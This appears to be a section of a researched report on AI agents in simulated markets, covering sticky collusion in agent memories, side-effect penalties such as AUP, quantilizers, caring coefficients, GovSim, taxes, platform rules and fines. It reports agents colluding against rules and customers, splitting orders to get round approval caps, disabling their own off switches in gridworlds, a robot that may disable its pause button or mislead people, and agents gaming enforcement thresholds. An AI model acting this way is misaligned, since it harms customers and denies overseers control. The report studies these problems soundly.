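Agents' memories can also preserve an arrangement after the reason for it has gone. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of agents working on a joint task in which a reward encouraged them to break a rule together. Once both agents had broken it in the same round twice, Cahyono saved their history. He then resumed it several times, with a different change each time, so that every pair could be compared with itself. There were 15 saved histories for each of three models. The table gives the percentage of later rounds in which both agents broke the rule:

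| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Reward continues, both replaced | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

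Pairs that had never received the reward did not collude, so the agents needed it to start colluding, but they often continued without it. Fines did not reliably stop the collusion either. When a message explained the fine, GPT-6-Luna's collusion fell to 19 percent of rounds, but the other two models still colluded in more than 80 percent.

After the reward had stopped, replacing one agent ended the collusion because the newcomer followed the rule. The remaining agent still broke the rule in 56 to 99 percent of its decisions, depending on the model. If the reward continued, the newcomer learned to break the rule too. With GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, collusion returned sooner than it formed between two new agents. When the newcomer was based on a different model, collusion still re-formed within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.

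Wiping both memories worked for every model, but deleting only part of them usually didn't. Removing the cause also worked reliably. The agents had begun breaking the rule when following it meant they couldn't approve any work. After Cahyono changed the task so that they could follow the rule and still approve work, the colluding agents went back to doing the task properly in all but 2 of 135 test cases, with their memories intact.

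In a cartel, unlike in this joint task, the reward doesn't stop by itself, because sellers keep profiting from high prices. The closest comparison is the case in which the reward continued and one agent was replaced, which suggests that replacing one colluding seller may not restore competition while the other keeps its memory. Collusion between Q-learning sellers may be easier to break up. Cahyono cites earlier work in which it failed against a new rival, because each seller had learned its strategy against a particular partner.

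Cahyono also tried the experiment in the pricing market that Fish and colleagues had used, but it didn't provide a usable test. In three markets where GPT-6-Luna sellers had settled on high prices, replacing one seller disrupted the pattern in 21 of 30 rounds. But the new sellers opened above the monopoly price, so the disruption raised prices. New agents in the joint task had followed the rule unless they had learned otherwise from a reward, whereas these sellers did not price competitively by default.

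The persistence may also be weaker in other settings. Cahyono used only pairs that had begun colluding within ten rounds, and slower pairs might have stopped more easily. In a smaller test on a different task, telling GPT-6-Luna that the reward had ended cut collusion to 1 of 25 rounds. In another test, with five histories, collusion faded once the rewarded rounds dropped out of the agents' memory. A short memory would probably do less to break up a cartel, because each profitable round would give the sellers a new reason to continue.

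## Limits built into the agent

Suppose a wholesaler offers seller A an exclusive contract that would raise A's earnings over the rest of the simulation from 100 to 120. Seller B depends on the same wholesaler, so if A signs, B's attainable value (the most it could still earn) falls from 100 to 20. B may struggle to win its customers back even if the contract later ends. An agent told only to make money will sign. A designer who wants A to decline can restrict what A may do, limit how hard it optimises, or change its objective so that B's loss counts.

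### Caps and approvals

The software through which an agent acts can cap the agent's stock or spending, or block exclusive contracts unless the owner approves them. A then can't accept the wholesaler's offer without the owner's approval, however profitable it looks. Enforcing these limits doesn't require estimating B's earnings, and an inspector can easily check whether they held.

Such limits cover only the actions the designer thought of. Suppose A needs approval for any order above $1,000, and the wholesaler has 5,000 bottles left at $1 each. A can buy them all in five orders of $1,000. A monthly cap of $2,500 would prevent that, but A could pay a third seller, C, to buy the other 2,500 bottles under its own cap and keep them off the market. C might take the money and sell the bottles anyway, much as most private deals in Emergence World fell through. But if A and C have the same owner,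 neither gains by cheating the other, and together they can spend twice one agent's cap.

Some kinds of control don't require spending. Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent by selling to it, and any seller can raise its prices without buying anything. Blocking email between sellers would have prevented the explicit cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, but the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues reached high prices without exchanging messages.

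Approval is most useful for irreversible deals, because asking first keeps the owner's choice open a little longer. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) analyses a small model in which a person makes errors 10 percent of the time and a robot asks for confirmation twice before obeying. If the errors are independent, a mistaken command gets through both checks 1 percent of the time. Approval protects B less, because the person approving the contract is A's owner, who gains 20 from it.

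### Optimising less

A signs the contract because it always chooses the most profitable plan. MIRI, an AI safety research institute, gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016 as a safer alternative.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as a record of how often ordinary sellers choose each plan. It ranks the plans by expected profit, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, favouring the ones that ordinary sellers choose more often. With q = 1, it imitates ordinary sellers. As q approaches 0, it picks the most profitable plan that any of them would choose.

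Keeping only a fraction q of the plans makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as before. If ordinary sellers sign a contract like A's once in 1,000 plans, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 signs it at most once in 100. The designer doesn't have to know which plans are harmful, as long as ordinary sellers rarely choose them.

That condition is also the main weakness. If one ordinary plan in ten includes such a contract, the same quantilizer might sign every time. The risk also grows with repeated choices, so an agent that draws a new plan each day, with a 1 percent chance of signing each time, has a 63 percent chance of signing at least once in 100 days. A smaller q brings more profit but a weaker guarantee, and at q = 0.001 the guarantee in this example disappears.

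A designer can instead make the agent a satisficer, which accepts any plan expected to earn at least a set amount, such as 100. Carrying on as before meets that target, but so does the exclusive contract, and a satisficer may choose either. When the outcome is uncertain, an agent that maximises its chance of meeting the target may prefer the contract. A, for example, would sign if doing so raised its chance of reaching 100 from 90 to 99 percent. A modest target can therefore still lead an agent to seek control, as a safeguard against falling short.

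Turner and Tadepalli's counting argument about power applies to satisficers and quantilizers too. The essay series *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* criticises quantilization for still relying on a utility function, and explores designs without one. Whatever the design, A will often have several acceptable plans, and it needs a reason to choose one that leaves B in business.

### Penalties for lost options

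Researchers first developed such limits for single robots that might damage their surroundings. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). The reachability of a state is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get there by the best route. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.73, and one the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The penalty for an action is the average amount by which it lowers the reachability of states compared with a baseline, such as doing nothing. If a robot pushes a crate into a corner and can't pull it out, the reachability of every state with the crate elsewhere drops to 0.

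Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, looked at goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation or AUP, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals:

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) ÷ SCALE(s)

PENALTY(s, a) = sum over the other goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

SCALE(s) = sum over the other goals i of Qᵢ(s, nothing).

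R is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could still achieve on goal i after that action, and Qᵢ(s, nothing) is the same figure if it does nothing for one step. The weight λ sets how cautious the agent is. The designer doesn't have to list the side effects to avoid. The other goals can even be random, because an action that wrecks something useful will usually affect many of them.

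The AUP penalty counts increases as well as decreases in the agent's ability to pursue goals. A penalty on decreases alone would not discourage an agent that is about to be shut down from disabling its off switch, because doing so preserves its ability to pursue almost every goal. The POWER theorem implies that gaining control also tends to increase an agent's ability to pursue many goals, so AUP should discourage that too.

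Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small gridworlds. In four of them the agent earned a point for reaching a goal square, and in the conveyor-belt test it earned one for saving a vase. Each test contained a side effect that the reward didn't mention:

| Side effect to avoid | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
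| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling its own off switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back on the belt to break | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The AUP agent used 30 random goals, though five were enough in one of the tests. Relative reachability failed two of the tests because of how the researchers had set it up. It penalised only decreases in reachability, so the agent could disable the switch. It also compared the present with a world in which the agent had never acted. The vase would have broken in that world, so the agent reduced its penalty by returning the vase to the belt after collecting the reward. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it uses AUP's baseline and also penalises increases.

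The successful AUP agent also had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that compared only single steps disabled its off switch. If it did nothing for one step, it could still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it immediately seemed to change little. In a worked case with γ = 0.996, the penalty was 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would have given 250. A seller could make the same mistake with the exclusive contract. If A assumes that it will sign tomorrow anyway, signing today seems to deprive B of only one day's trade.

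If the penalty's weight, λ, is too large, the agent becomes useless. Reaching the goal square ended the game and left the agent unable to pursue any other goal, so the scaled penalty was 1 and the reward for finishing was 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, this reward was negative and the agent never finished.

AUP protects the agent's own options and only incidentally protects those of other participants. If A cancelled a delivery that only B could use, A's ability to achieve each goal might not change, in which case the penalty would be 0.

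### Counting other agents' options

To protect B directly, a designer can subtract B's loss, multiplied by a weight λ, from A's reward. The contract is then worth 120 − 80λ to A, compared with 100 if A declines, so A declines if λ is above 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. In general, the weight must exceed the agent's gain divided by the other participant's loss. This threshold depends on the units. If the designer divides B's loss by B's original 100, as AUP's scaling does, the loss becomes 0.8 and the weight must exceed 25.

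Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, trained agents with rewards of this kind. In the basic version, the agent finishes its own task and then receives an extra reward based on what others can expect to achieve from the state it leaves behind:

total = α₁ × own reward + α₂ × expected value to others.

The researchers call α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients. They tested several versions in Craft World, a grid in which agents collect wood and a hammer to make a box in a locked factory. There is only one key. Every step costs a point, so all the scores are negative. When two agents worked at the same time and α₁ was 1, the results depended on α₂:

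| α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

These thresholds follow from the same division as in the contract example. The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so a weight above 1/90 is enough. It loses 8 points by letting the second agent go first and saves it 8, which requires a weight above 1. Very little concern for others prevented most of the harm here, but only because the first agent lost so little by returning the key.

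Caring about one agent can hurt another. In another example, one agent hates others walking through its garden. A second agent that cares a little about the first takes a longer path. If it cares a lot, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer path too. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also warn that the extra reward can give an agent a reason never to finish, because by continuing it avoids the penalty for the state it would leave behind.

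An agent can also protect others' choices without knowing what they value. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained helpers to increase the choice available to another agent, the leader. They measured choice in three ways. The first counts the states the leader can reach within n steps. The second uses entropy, which also accounts for how likely each state is. Two equally likely states have an entropy of 1 bit, but if one has a probability of 90 percent, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. The third is the entropy of the leader's next action alone, which is much easier to calculate.

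In one gridworld, the helper learned to stand on a switch that held a door open for the leader. In a foraging game where two agents had to collect apples together, a helper rewarded only for the leader's choice did about as well as one that shared the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader from its pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's reward did.

The method failed when the helper looked only a short way ahead. In one test, the leader's apple was at the end of a narrow corridor, and the helper blocked the entrance because the leader would have fewer moves available inside. In a market, such a helper might keep a seller from specialising in its best product because that would narrow the seller's range. The entropy of the next action is also a doubtful measure of a seller's choice, since a seller that knows exactly which price to charge would appear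 to have no choice.

Heitzig and Potham make human power the agent's entire objective. For each goal a person might have, the agent estimates the probability that the person could achieve it. It squares these probabilities and adds the squares to get an effective number of options, X. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has an X of 2. A person who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has an X of 4 × 0.5², or 1. The person's power is the base-2 logarithm of X.

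The agent adds up 1/X for everyone, where X is the number of options a person has, and tries to keep the total low. Reducing one person from two options to one raises the total by 0.5. Giving more options to someone else who already has two lowers it by less than 0.5, however many are added. The agent therefore won't take away one person's last choice to give more options to someone who already has a choice.

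Heitzig and Potham tested this in a gridworld with one robot and one simulated human behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way, although it had no information about where the human wanted to go. But their analysis of other situations found that the robot may disable its own pause button if it estimates that it is very useful to people. It may also mislead people about one another when false beliefs would help them achieve more.

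### Asking what would happen if everyone did it

The methods so far change an agent's actions or its objective, but a designer can also change how a language model reasons. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource for 12 months. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each agent chooses its monthly catch privately, then learns what the others took and can talk to them. The remaining fish double each month, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the lake collapses. The agents can therefore take 10 tons each, or 50 in total, every month indefinitely. Over a year that gives each agent 120 tons, compared with 20 if they empty the lake in the first month.

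Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times across three versions of a simulation in which agents shared fish, pasture or clean water. Most models used up the resource. GPT-4o kept it going for the full year in 53.3 percent of its runs, Claude 3 Opus in 46.7 percent and GPT-4-turbo in 40 percent. Smaller models such as Llama-3-8B never sustained it past the first month. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21 percent.

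The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's prompt saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. This draws on universalization, the moral test of asking "what if everybody does this?" Adding this sentence made the resource last significantly longer.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing experiment three times per model in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. Large models sustained the lake with or without the extra sentence, while smaller ones failed without it. The researchers also mixed DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini and found that stronger models could lead weaker ones to behave more sustainably. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies self-government in GovSim and cites a second replication and an experiment with elected leaders.

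It isn't clear that universalization made the agents more restrained, because the added sentence also states the sustainable limit, which a small model might have been unable to calculate. Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to the models' inability to predict the long-term effects of their actions. A prompt that stated the limit without mentioning what everyone else might do would show how much of the improvement came from being given the limit.

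### When consideration becomes collusion

Only the five agents depend on the fish in the lake, but a market also has customers, and a seller that considers only other sellers may harm them. A seller that asks "what if everybody does this?" before cutting its price has a reason to keep it high, because all the sellers would earn less if they all cut their prices. GPT-4's notes about avoiding price wars followed much the same reasoning.

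Caring coefficients have this problem too. In the earlier market where two sellers chose quantities, competition set the price at $40. If each seller weights the other's profit equally with its own, they act like a cartel, maximising their joint profit and raising the price to the monopoly level of $55. If they also give customers' gains equal weight, the price falls to the production cost of $10, which leaves the sellers nothing to pay their rent with.

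A penalty that counts only rivals' losses also discourages ordinary competition. Suppose A can buy a better cooler instead of signing the contract. The cooler also raises A's earnings from 100 to 120 and cuts B's attainable value from 100 to 20, because customers prefer cold water. With a weight of 0.3, A subtracts 24 for B's loss, which is more than its gain of 20, so it turns down the cooler as well as the contract.

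If A also counts the effects on customers, it buys the cooler but still declines the contract. If the cooler is worth 100 to customers and A gives that gain the same weight, it adds 30, which is enough to justify the purchase. If the contract leaves customers 40 worse off, A subtracts another 12 and has even more reason to decline. This works only if A treats customers' gains as a benefit. AUP penalises any change, so it would treat their gain from the cooler as another side effect. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' basic version counts gains and losses alike, but another of their versions ignores improvements and would still reject the cooler.

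Heitzig and Potham's objective avoids part of this problem because it counts only humans. B's closure matters only if it leaves people with fewer options, for example by removing the owner's income or the customers' only alternative to A. In a simulation where every participant is an AI agent, though, the designer would first have to decide which agents stand for people.

### Estimating what a rival could still earn

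A has to estimate B's attainable value, and a moderate error can reverse its decision. If A thinks the contract would leave B with 60 when it would really leave 20, it puts B's loss at only 40. With a weight of 0.3, the penalty is 12, which is less than A's gain of 20, so A signs. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume that the agent has a range of possible values for others and do not specify how it would get them.

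In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman had an agent estimate another's reward by imagining itself in the other's position. This method is more plausible for two sellers that both want profit than for a seller and a customer. But a seller usually can't see how much cash its rival has, and it can't safely rely on the rival's answer if it asks. If seller B persuades a considerate seller A that any price cut by A would ruin B, A will keep its price high.

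The evidence for most of these methods comes from settings much simpler than a market. The tests of AUP, caring coefficients and human power described here all used gridworlds, although AUP has also worked in SafeLife, a more complex grid game. Franzmeyer and colleagues went beyond gridworlds to foraging and tag, but their agents were still small learning programs. GovSim tested universalization with language models that shared a resource but didn't compete for customers.

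An AUP-inspired penalty has also worked with a language-model agent. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) used scores from smaller models in place of attainable values. In a MACHIAVELLI benchmark game with no competing firms, the penalty cut ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 percent, and the agent earned about the same reward.

### Restrained agents and unrestrained rivals

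If A declines the contract, the wholesaler may offer it to B. Suppose B will apply whatever A does, and each has an even chance if both apply. A then earns 70 on average by applying and 20 by standing aside. A's application costs B 50 on average, since B would otherwise be sure of 120. With a weight of 0.3, the penalty is only 15, which is less than the 50 A gains, so A applies. A would stand aside only if the weight were above 1.

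With a weight between 0.25 and 1, A therefore competes for the contract unless B does. But A has to predict correctly what B will do, and B may be learning about A at the same time. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the other agents fixed policies. A weight above 1 would make A easy to exploit, because B could get every such contract just by applying.

How much an agent loses through restraint also depends on what it refuses to do. A seller that refuses to collude, as Claude Opus 5.5 did, can still compete on price, but one that declines an exclusive contract has no similar way to make up the loss if its rival signs.

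Piatti and colleagues used GovSim to test how restrained agents fare against a selfish one. They gave four GPT-4o agents three months to establish a way of sharing a resource, then added a newcomer whose goal was to maximise its own profit. The number of runs that lasted the full year fell from 8 in 15 to 5 in 15, which could easily be chance. But the average catch per agent fell by almost half, from 66.0 to 34.8, and the catches became much less equal. The original agents could see what the newcomer took and talk to it. In one run, the newcomer made a large catch in its first month, then took less after discussions with the others.

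## Rules built into the economy

A seller that turns down an exclusive contract may lose its business to a rival that signs. A ban that binds every seller removes this risk. In the earlier example, A and B each earn 100 if neither signs, but only 70 on average if both apply for the contract and have an equal chance of getting it. Both should therefore prefer a ban, although each would gain by signing if the other did not.

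A fine can have the same effect, but if it is small, the outcome depends on what each seller expects the other to do. If A expects B to stay out, any fine above 20 keeps A out too. If A expects B to apply, only a fine above 100 keeps A out, because being shut out would cost it so much. With a fine of 50, both sellers could stay out or both could apply, and in either case neither would gain by changing its decision alone.

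### Taxes and redistribution

A tax reduces what an agent gains from dominating a market, but perhaps not by enough to deter it. Suppose the owner of the lobby takes half of each seller's profit and divides the money equally among A, B and C, even if some have closed. Once A has driven out the other two, it makes $600 a day, pays $300 in tax and gets $100 back, which leaves it with $400. The price war then pays off if the simulation runs for more than about 13 days, compared with 12 without the tax. Even a 100 percent tax would leave A with $200 a day, twice what it made under competition.

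With the 50 percent tax, B and C each receive $100 a day for staying closed, the same amount they used to earn by selling water. The customers still pay $3. Redistribution kept poorer agents trading in the yard-sale model because all they needed was money, but in the lobby it can pay them not to compete.

Taxes also change how much agents work and trade. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes a program, called the planner, that was trained to set good tax rates despite these responses. In the simulation, four or ten learning agents move around a map, gather wood and stone, trade them for coins, and build houses. Some agents earn more per house than others. Those that earn the most per house learned to buy materials and build, while the rest learned to gather and sell. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner sets a rate for each income bracket. The agents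 then share the revenue equally.

Training the planner and the agents at the same time is difficult because the agents' best behaviour changes whenever the planner changes a tax rate. The planner may therefore judge a tax by the response of agents that haven't yet adapted to it. To address this, Zheng and colleagues gradually introduced the agents' penalty for working, then exposed them to highly random tax rates before the planner began to optimise.

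In a simple economy where each agent made one decision, the planner found nearly the same tax rates as a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly income responds to taxation. In the house-building economy with four agents, the planner beat the formula by 12 percent on equality multiplied by productivity, and by 8 percent on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to low earners. With ten agents, the gains were 8.6 and 2 percent.

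The formula did worse partly because it leaves out how one agent's response to a tax affects other agents. When the tax on the most skilled builder's top income rose, the builder bought fewer materials. The price of materials fell and the gatherers earned less, although their incomes were too low to be taxed at that rate.

High earners learned to avoid tax by moving income between years. The planner tended to tax middle incomes heavily and the incomes just above them lightly. Suppose the rate is 50 percent on coins between 40 and 160, and 10 percent on all others. An agent that earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 128 in tax. If it earns 40 in one year and 280 in the next, it pays only 80. Zheng and colleagues did not see this behaviour under a schedule modelled on US federal income tax. Rates in that schedule rise with income, so bunching income into one year can't save tax. Despite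 the avoidance, the planner achieved higher welfare than that schedule did.

An earlier preprint, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported a 16 percent gain in the trade-off between equality and productivity. It also tested a learned tax with people recruited online, where the tax achieved a trade-off similar to that of the Saez formula, and higher welfare when low earners were given more weight. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that which tax is best depends on the measure. The ranking also assumes that agents can't respond in ways the simulation leaves out. An agent that could hide income or move to another economy might undo much of the gain.

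Language models can act as both the workers and the tax planner. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 100 copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct different skills and personas based on US census data. Each copy chose how many hours to work, and another copy, the planner, set the tax rates. The planner's final tax schedule raised welfare by 93 percent over US federal rates. A Saez schedule that the researchers tuned by searching around the planner's solution raised it by 114 percent.

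The researchers claim in the abstract to improve on Saez solutions, but the Saez schedule scored higher in both main comparisons. The planner also needed time to see how workers responded. It reached 62 percent of the best welfare the researchers found when tax years lasted 8 steps, and 90 percent when they lasted 128. The workers couldn't trade, so the experiment doesn't test whether a tax prevents one of them from controlling a market.

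### Steering customers towards lower prices

An online marketplace can influence prices more directly, because it decides which sellers customers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) studies two rules that reward price cuts with extra customers. It tests both on Q-learning sellers in a market closely based on the one Calvano and colleagues used.

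Under the simpler rule, customers see only the cheapest few sellers. If the sellers don't collude, some cut their prices to cost to be shown. Customers lose some variety but still gain overall if the platform shows at least about 37 percent of the products. The rule also makes cheating on a cartel more tempting, because a seller that undercuts the others shares the customers with fewer rivals. But sellers that are patient enough can keep colluding, and then prices fall too little to make up for the lost variety.

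The results for two sellers depended on how different their products were:

| | More different products | Nearly identical products |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | $1.47 | $1.10 |
| Monopoly price | $1.93 | $1.89 |
| Average price without the rule | $1.68 | $1.74 |
| Change in price when customers see only the cheapest | −7% | −8% |
| Change in consumer surplus | −7% | +35% |

The price cuts were similar, but customers lost little by seeing only one of two nearly identical products. The programs' learning settings also mattered. Johnson and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of these settings, with 70 percent of customers seeing only one seller. Customers gained in 83 percent of the combinations when the products were nearly identical, but in only 13 percent when the products differed more.

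The stronger rule gives the cheapest seller all the customers and lets it keep them in later rounds, unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set cushion. This weakens the punishment that could hold a cartel together. In the lobby, suppose all three sellers charge $3 and make $200 a day each, and the cushion is $2. A cuts its price to $2.99 and gets every customer. The next day A drops its price to $2, so a rival would have to charge less than $0 to take the customers back. A makes $300 a day from then on. B and C could each do the same, so all three have a reason to break the cartel first.

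In theory, a large enough cushion prevents any cartel from holding prices above cost, however patient the sellers are. The Q-learning sellers cut their prices substantially under this rule, and consumer surplus sometimes rose by more than 75 percent. In the 2023 published version, Johnson and colleagues explain that such rules stop the programs from taking turns serving customers and splitting the profits, which is an obvious way around a rule that rewards only today's lowest price.

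Under the stronger rule, one seller serves everyone each day, so the concentration index reaches its maximum of 10,000, even though customers pay less. The rule can also protect that seller from a better one. If A charges $1 and a newcomer could profitably charge 60 cents, a $2 cushion keeps the newcomer out. Johnson and colleagues raise this problem for an even simpler rule, under which the first seller to offer the lowest price keeps all the customers until it raises its price. A smaller cushion would let the newcomer in, but it would make it easier for a cartel to punish a member that breaks the agreement.

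*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) notes that a monopoly platform has a direct incentive to keep prices high if it takes a commission on sales. In the earlier market where two sellers chose quantities, a platform with a 10 percent commission earns slightly more when the sellers collude ($247.50 from 45 sales at $55) than when they compete ($240 from 60 sales at $40). If it charges $1 per sale instead, it earns more under competition ($60) than under collusion ($45).

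*Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (2023) found that when sellers use pricing algorithms, a platform that tries to help customers by showing them more products can harm them instead.

### Fines that follow the evidence

An operator can also watch for collusion and punish it. The punishment deters a seller if

p × S ≥ profit from colluding − profit from competing,

where p is the chance that the operator detects and punishes the collusion, and S is the expected penalty. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this approach in the market that Lin and colleagues had used, where two firms each make two products. Dividing the products at monopoly prices raises each firm's profit there from about $1,444 a round to $1,800, a gain of $356.

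The lowest fine in the test was 35 percent of a firm's profit for the round, or $630 on $1,800. According to the formula, this fine deters collusion if the chance of being fined is above 57 percent. Repeat offenders could lose all their profit for the round, and a 20 percent chance of that fine is enough to deter collusion.

The researchers compared three conditions. In one, the firms had no rules against collusion. In another, the prompt contained a written ban on colluding or dividing the market. In the third, a program checked the firms' public output for signs of collusion, such as each firm specialising in one product. A second program issued warnings, then fines, and as a last resort suspended a firm from the market. Firms could recover their good standing by competing again, and they received a notice of their status every round. The researchers used three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4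 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both in matching and in mixed pairs, for a total of 90 runs in each condition:

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |

Enforcement lowered the average score by 1.28 points compared with no rules. The drop was also 1.28 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is larger than the typical variation between runs. The score fell in all six pairings. The written ban had no consistent effect, and two GPT-5 Minis colluded more with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93).

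Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that agents under pressure to make a profit don't reliably obey written bans. That conclusion fits these models, but in the pricing market of Riemer and colleagues, GPT-5.4 charged the competitive price when its prompt told it to avoid collusion. A ban may be enough for some models, but an operator that lets anyone bring an agent can't count on getting only those models.

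The fines did not deter the firms completely. There were 427 fines and 303 warnings, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one penalty or other enforcement action. Total profit was 16 percent lower than with no rules, but the fines themselves account for some of that drop, so it doesn't measure how much customers gained. Some of the change in the firms' behaviour may also have come from the notices rather than the fines. Running the experiment with notices alone would show how much difference the fines made.

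A larger problem is that the collusion score uses the same kind of evidence as the enforcement program. It measures whether firms specialise and dominate a product, but not whether prices are high. Suppose each firm makes 36 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 24 of the other. Both products then sell for $70, the monopoly price, and each firm earns $1,560, more than under competition. But specialisation and concentration are both below their competitive levels, so the run would score 0, "no evidence" of collusion.

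The enforcement program also checks for firms whose output stays too similar, but that check may or may not catch this arrangement. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds. The researchers did not test three or more firms, or firms that can write to each other, as the sellers in Vending-Bench Arena can.

### Designing the market itself

The rules of trade can affect who gains even when nobody breaks them. In Chupilkin's experiment with five sets of rules, buyers received 83.7 percent of the gains from trade when sellers posted prices and buyers could only accept or refuse. When buyers posted the prices, they received 14.3 percent. The side that named the price made such attractive offers that the other side got most of the gains.

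Central matching of bids worked best on average, but the choice of model mattered too. The share of possible gains that the traders achieved differed by 32 percentage points between the best and worst rules, averaged over the four models, and by 24 points between the best and worst models, averaged over the five sets of rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved all the possible gains with central matching but only 35 percent of them in a continuous auction, where traders arrived one at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best in that auction and worst in one-to-one bargaining.

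An operator therefore can't assume that a rule tested on one model will work as well with another. The experiment also had only four buyers and four sellers, and each market lasted five periods. It measured how efficiently they traded and didn't test whether one seller could take over the market.

Proposals for larger agent economies go well beyond what researchers have tested. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) suggests auctions to allocate resources fairly and "mission economies" that direct agents towards social goals. It also suggests that one agent could pay another to give way. If two assistants want the same hotel room, for example, the one that settles for something else could receive agent currency to spend on a later request.

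Such payments could prevent the exclusive contract. A gains 20 by signing and B loses 80, so A won't sign if it has to compensate B in full. But auctioning the contract wouldn't prevent the exclusion, even if the auction were fair to both bidders. A and B each stand to earn 120 with the contract and 20 without it, so either would pay up to 100 to win. If they bid that much, both end up with 20, the wholesaler collects 100, and one seller is still shut out.

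Tomašev and colleagues call an agent economy permeable if events inside it can affect the human economy, and the other way round. A separate currency for agents, with human oversight of exchanges into ordinary money, could keep a crash among agents from spreading to the human economy. They point to the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading seems to have set off a sudden fall in share prices.

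A boundary limits what an agent can do with its winnings, so A can't readily turn a monopoly among agents into control of a real supplier. It doesn't help B inside the economy. A boundary is also hard to maintain, since no single company or user controls how permeable the economy is. Any business that lets its agents trade freely with the outside may gain an advantage over those that don't, and an economy with no outside connections would be of little use.

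### Collusion without an agreement

Antitrust law already binds human sellers, but courts usually look for an agreement. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) notes that sellers can collude tacitly without explicit communication that could serve as evidence in court. A ban on all high prices would also catch innocent sellers who charge more because their costs have risen.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proposes testing whether the seller's behaviour would be competitive under some plausible costs and demand. In the earlier two-seller market, the shared monopoly price was $55 when each unit cost $10. Two competing sellers would also charge $55 if each unit cost $32.50. A regulator should therefore treat the price as possibly innocent unless it can rule out such a high cost, for example because it knows the cost is $10.

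Riemer and colleagues propose that regulators test how a pricing agent behaves before firms may use it. Such a test doesn't require finding an agreement or trusting the model's explanation, but the result depends on what the test measures. A test based on profit would have approved their small DeepSeek model with the anti-cartel prompt, even though its prices were very high. The test would also have to cover the agent's likely competitors and its prompt, which a firm could change after the agent passed.

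California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, deals with a narrower problem. It covers pricing algorithms that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data. It forbids using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing another business into adopting the price it recommends. The law also makes cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to present facts that tend to rule out independent action. But two sellers whose separate agents learn to keep prices high without conspiracy or coercion would probably still fall outside the law.

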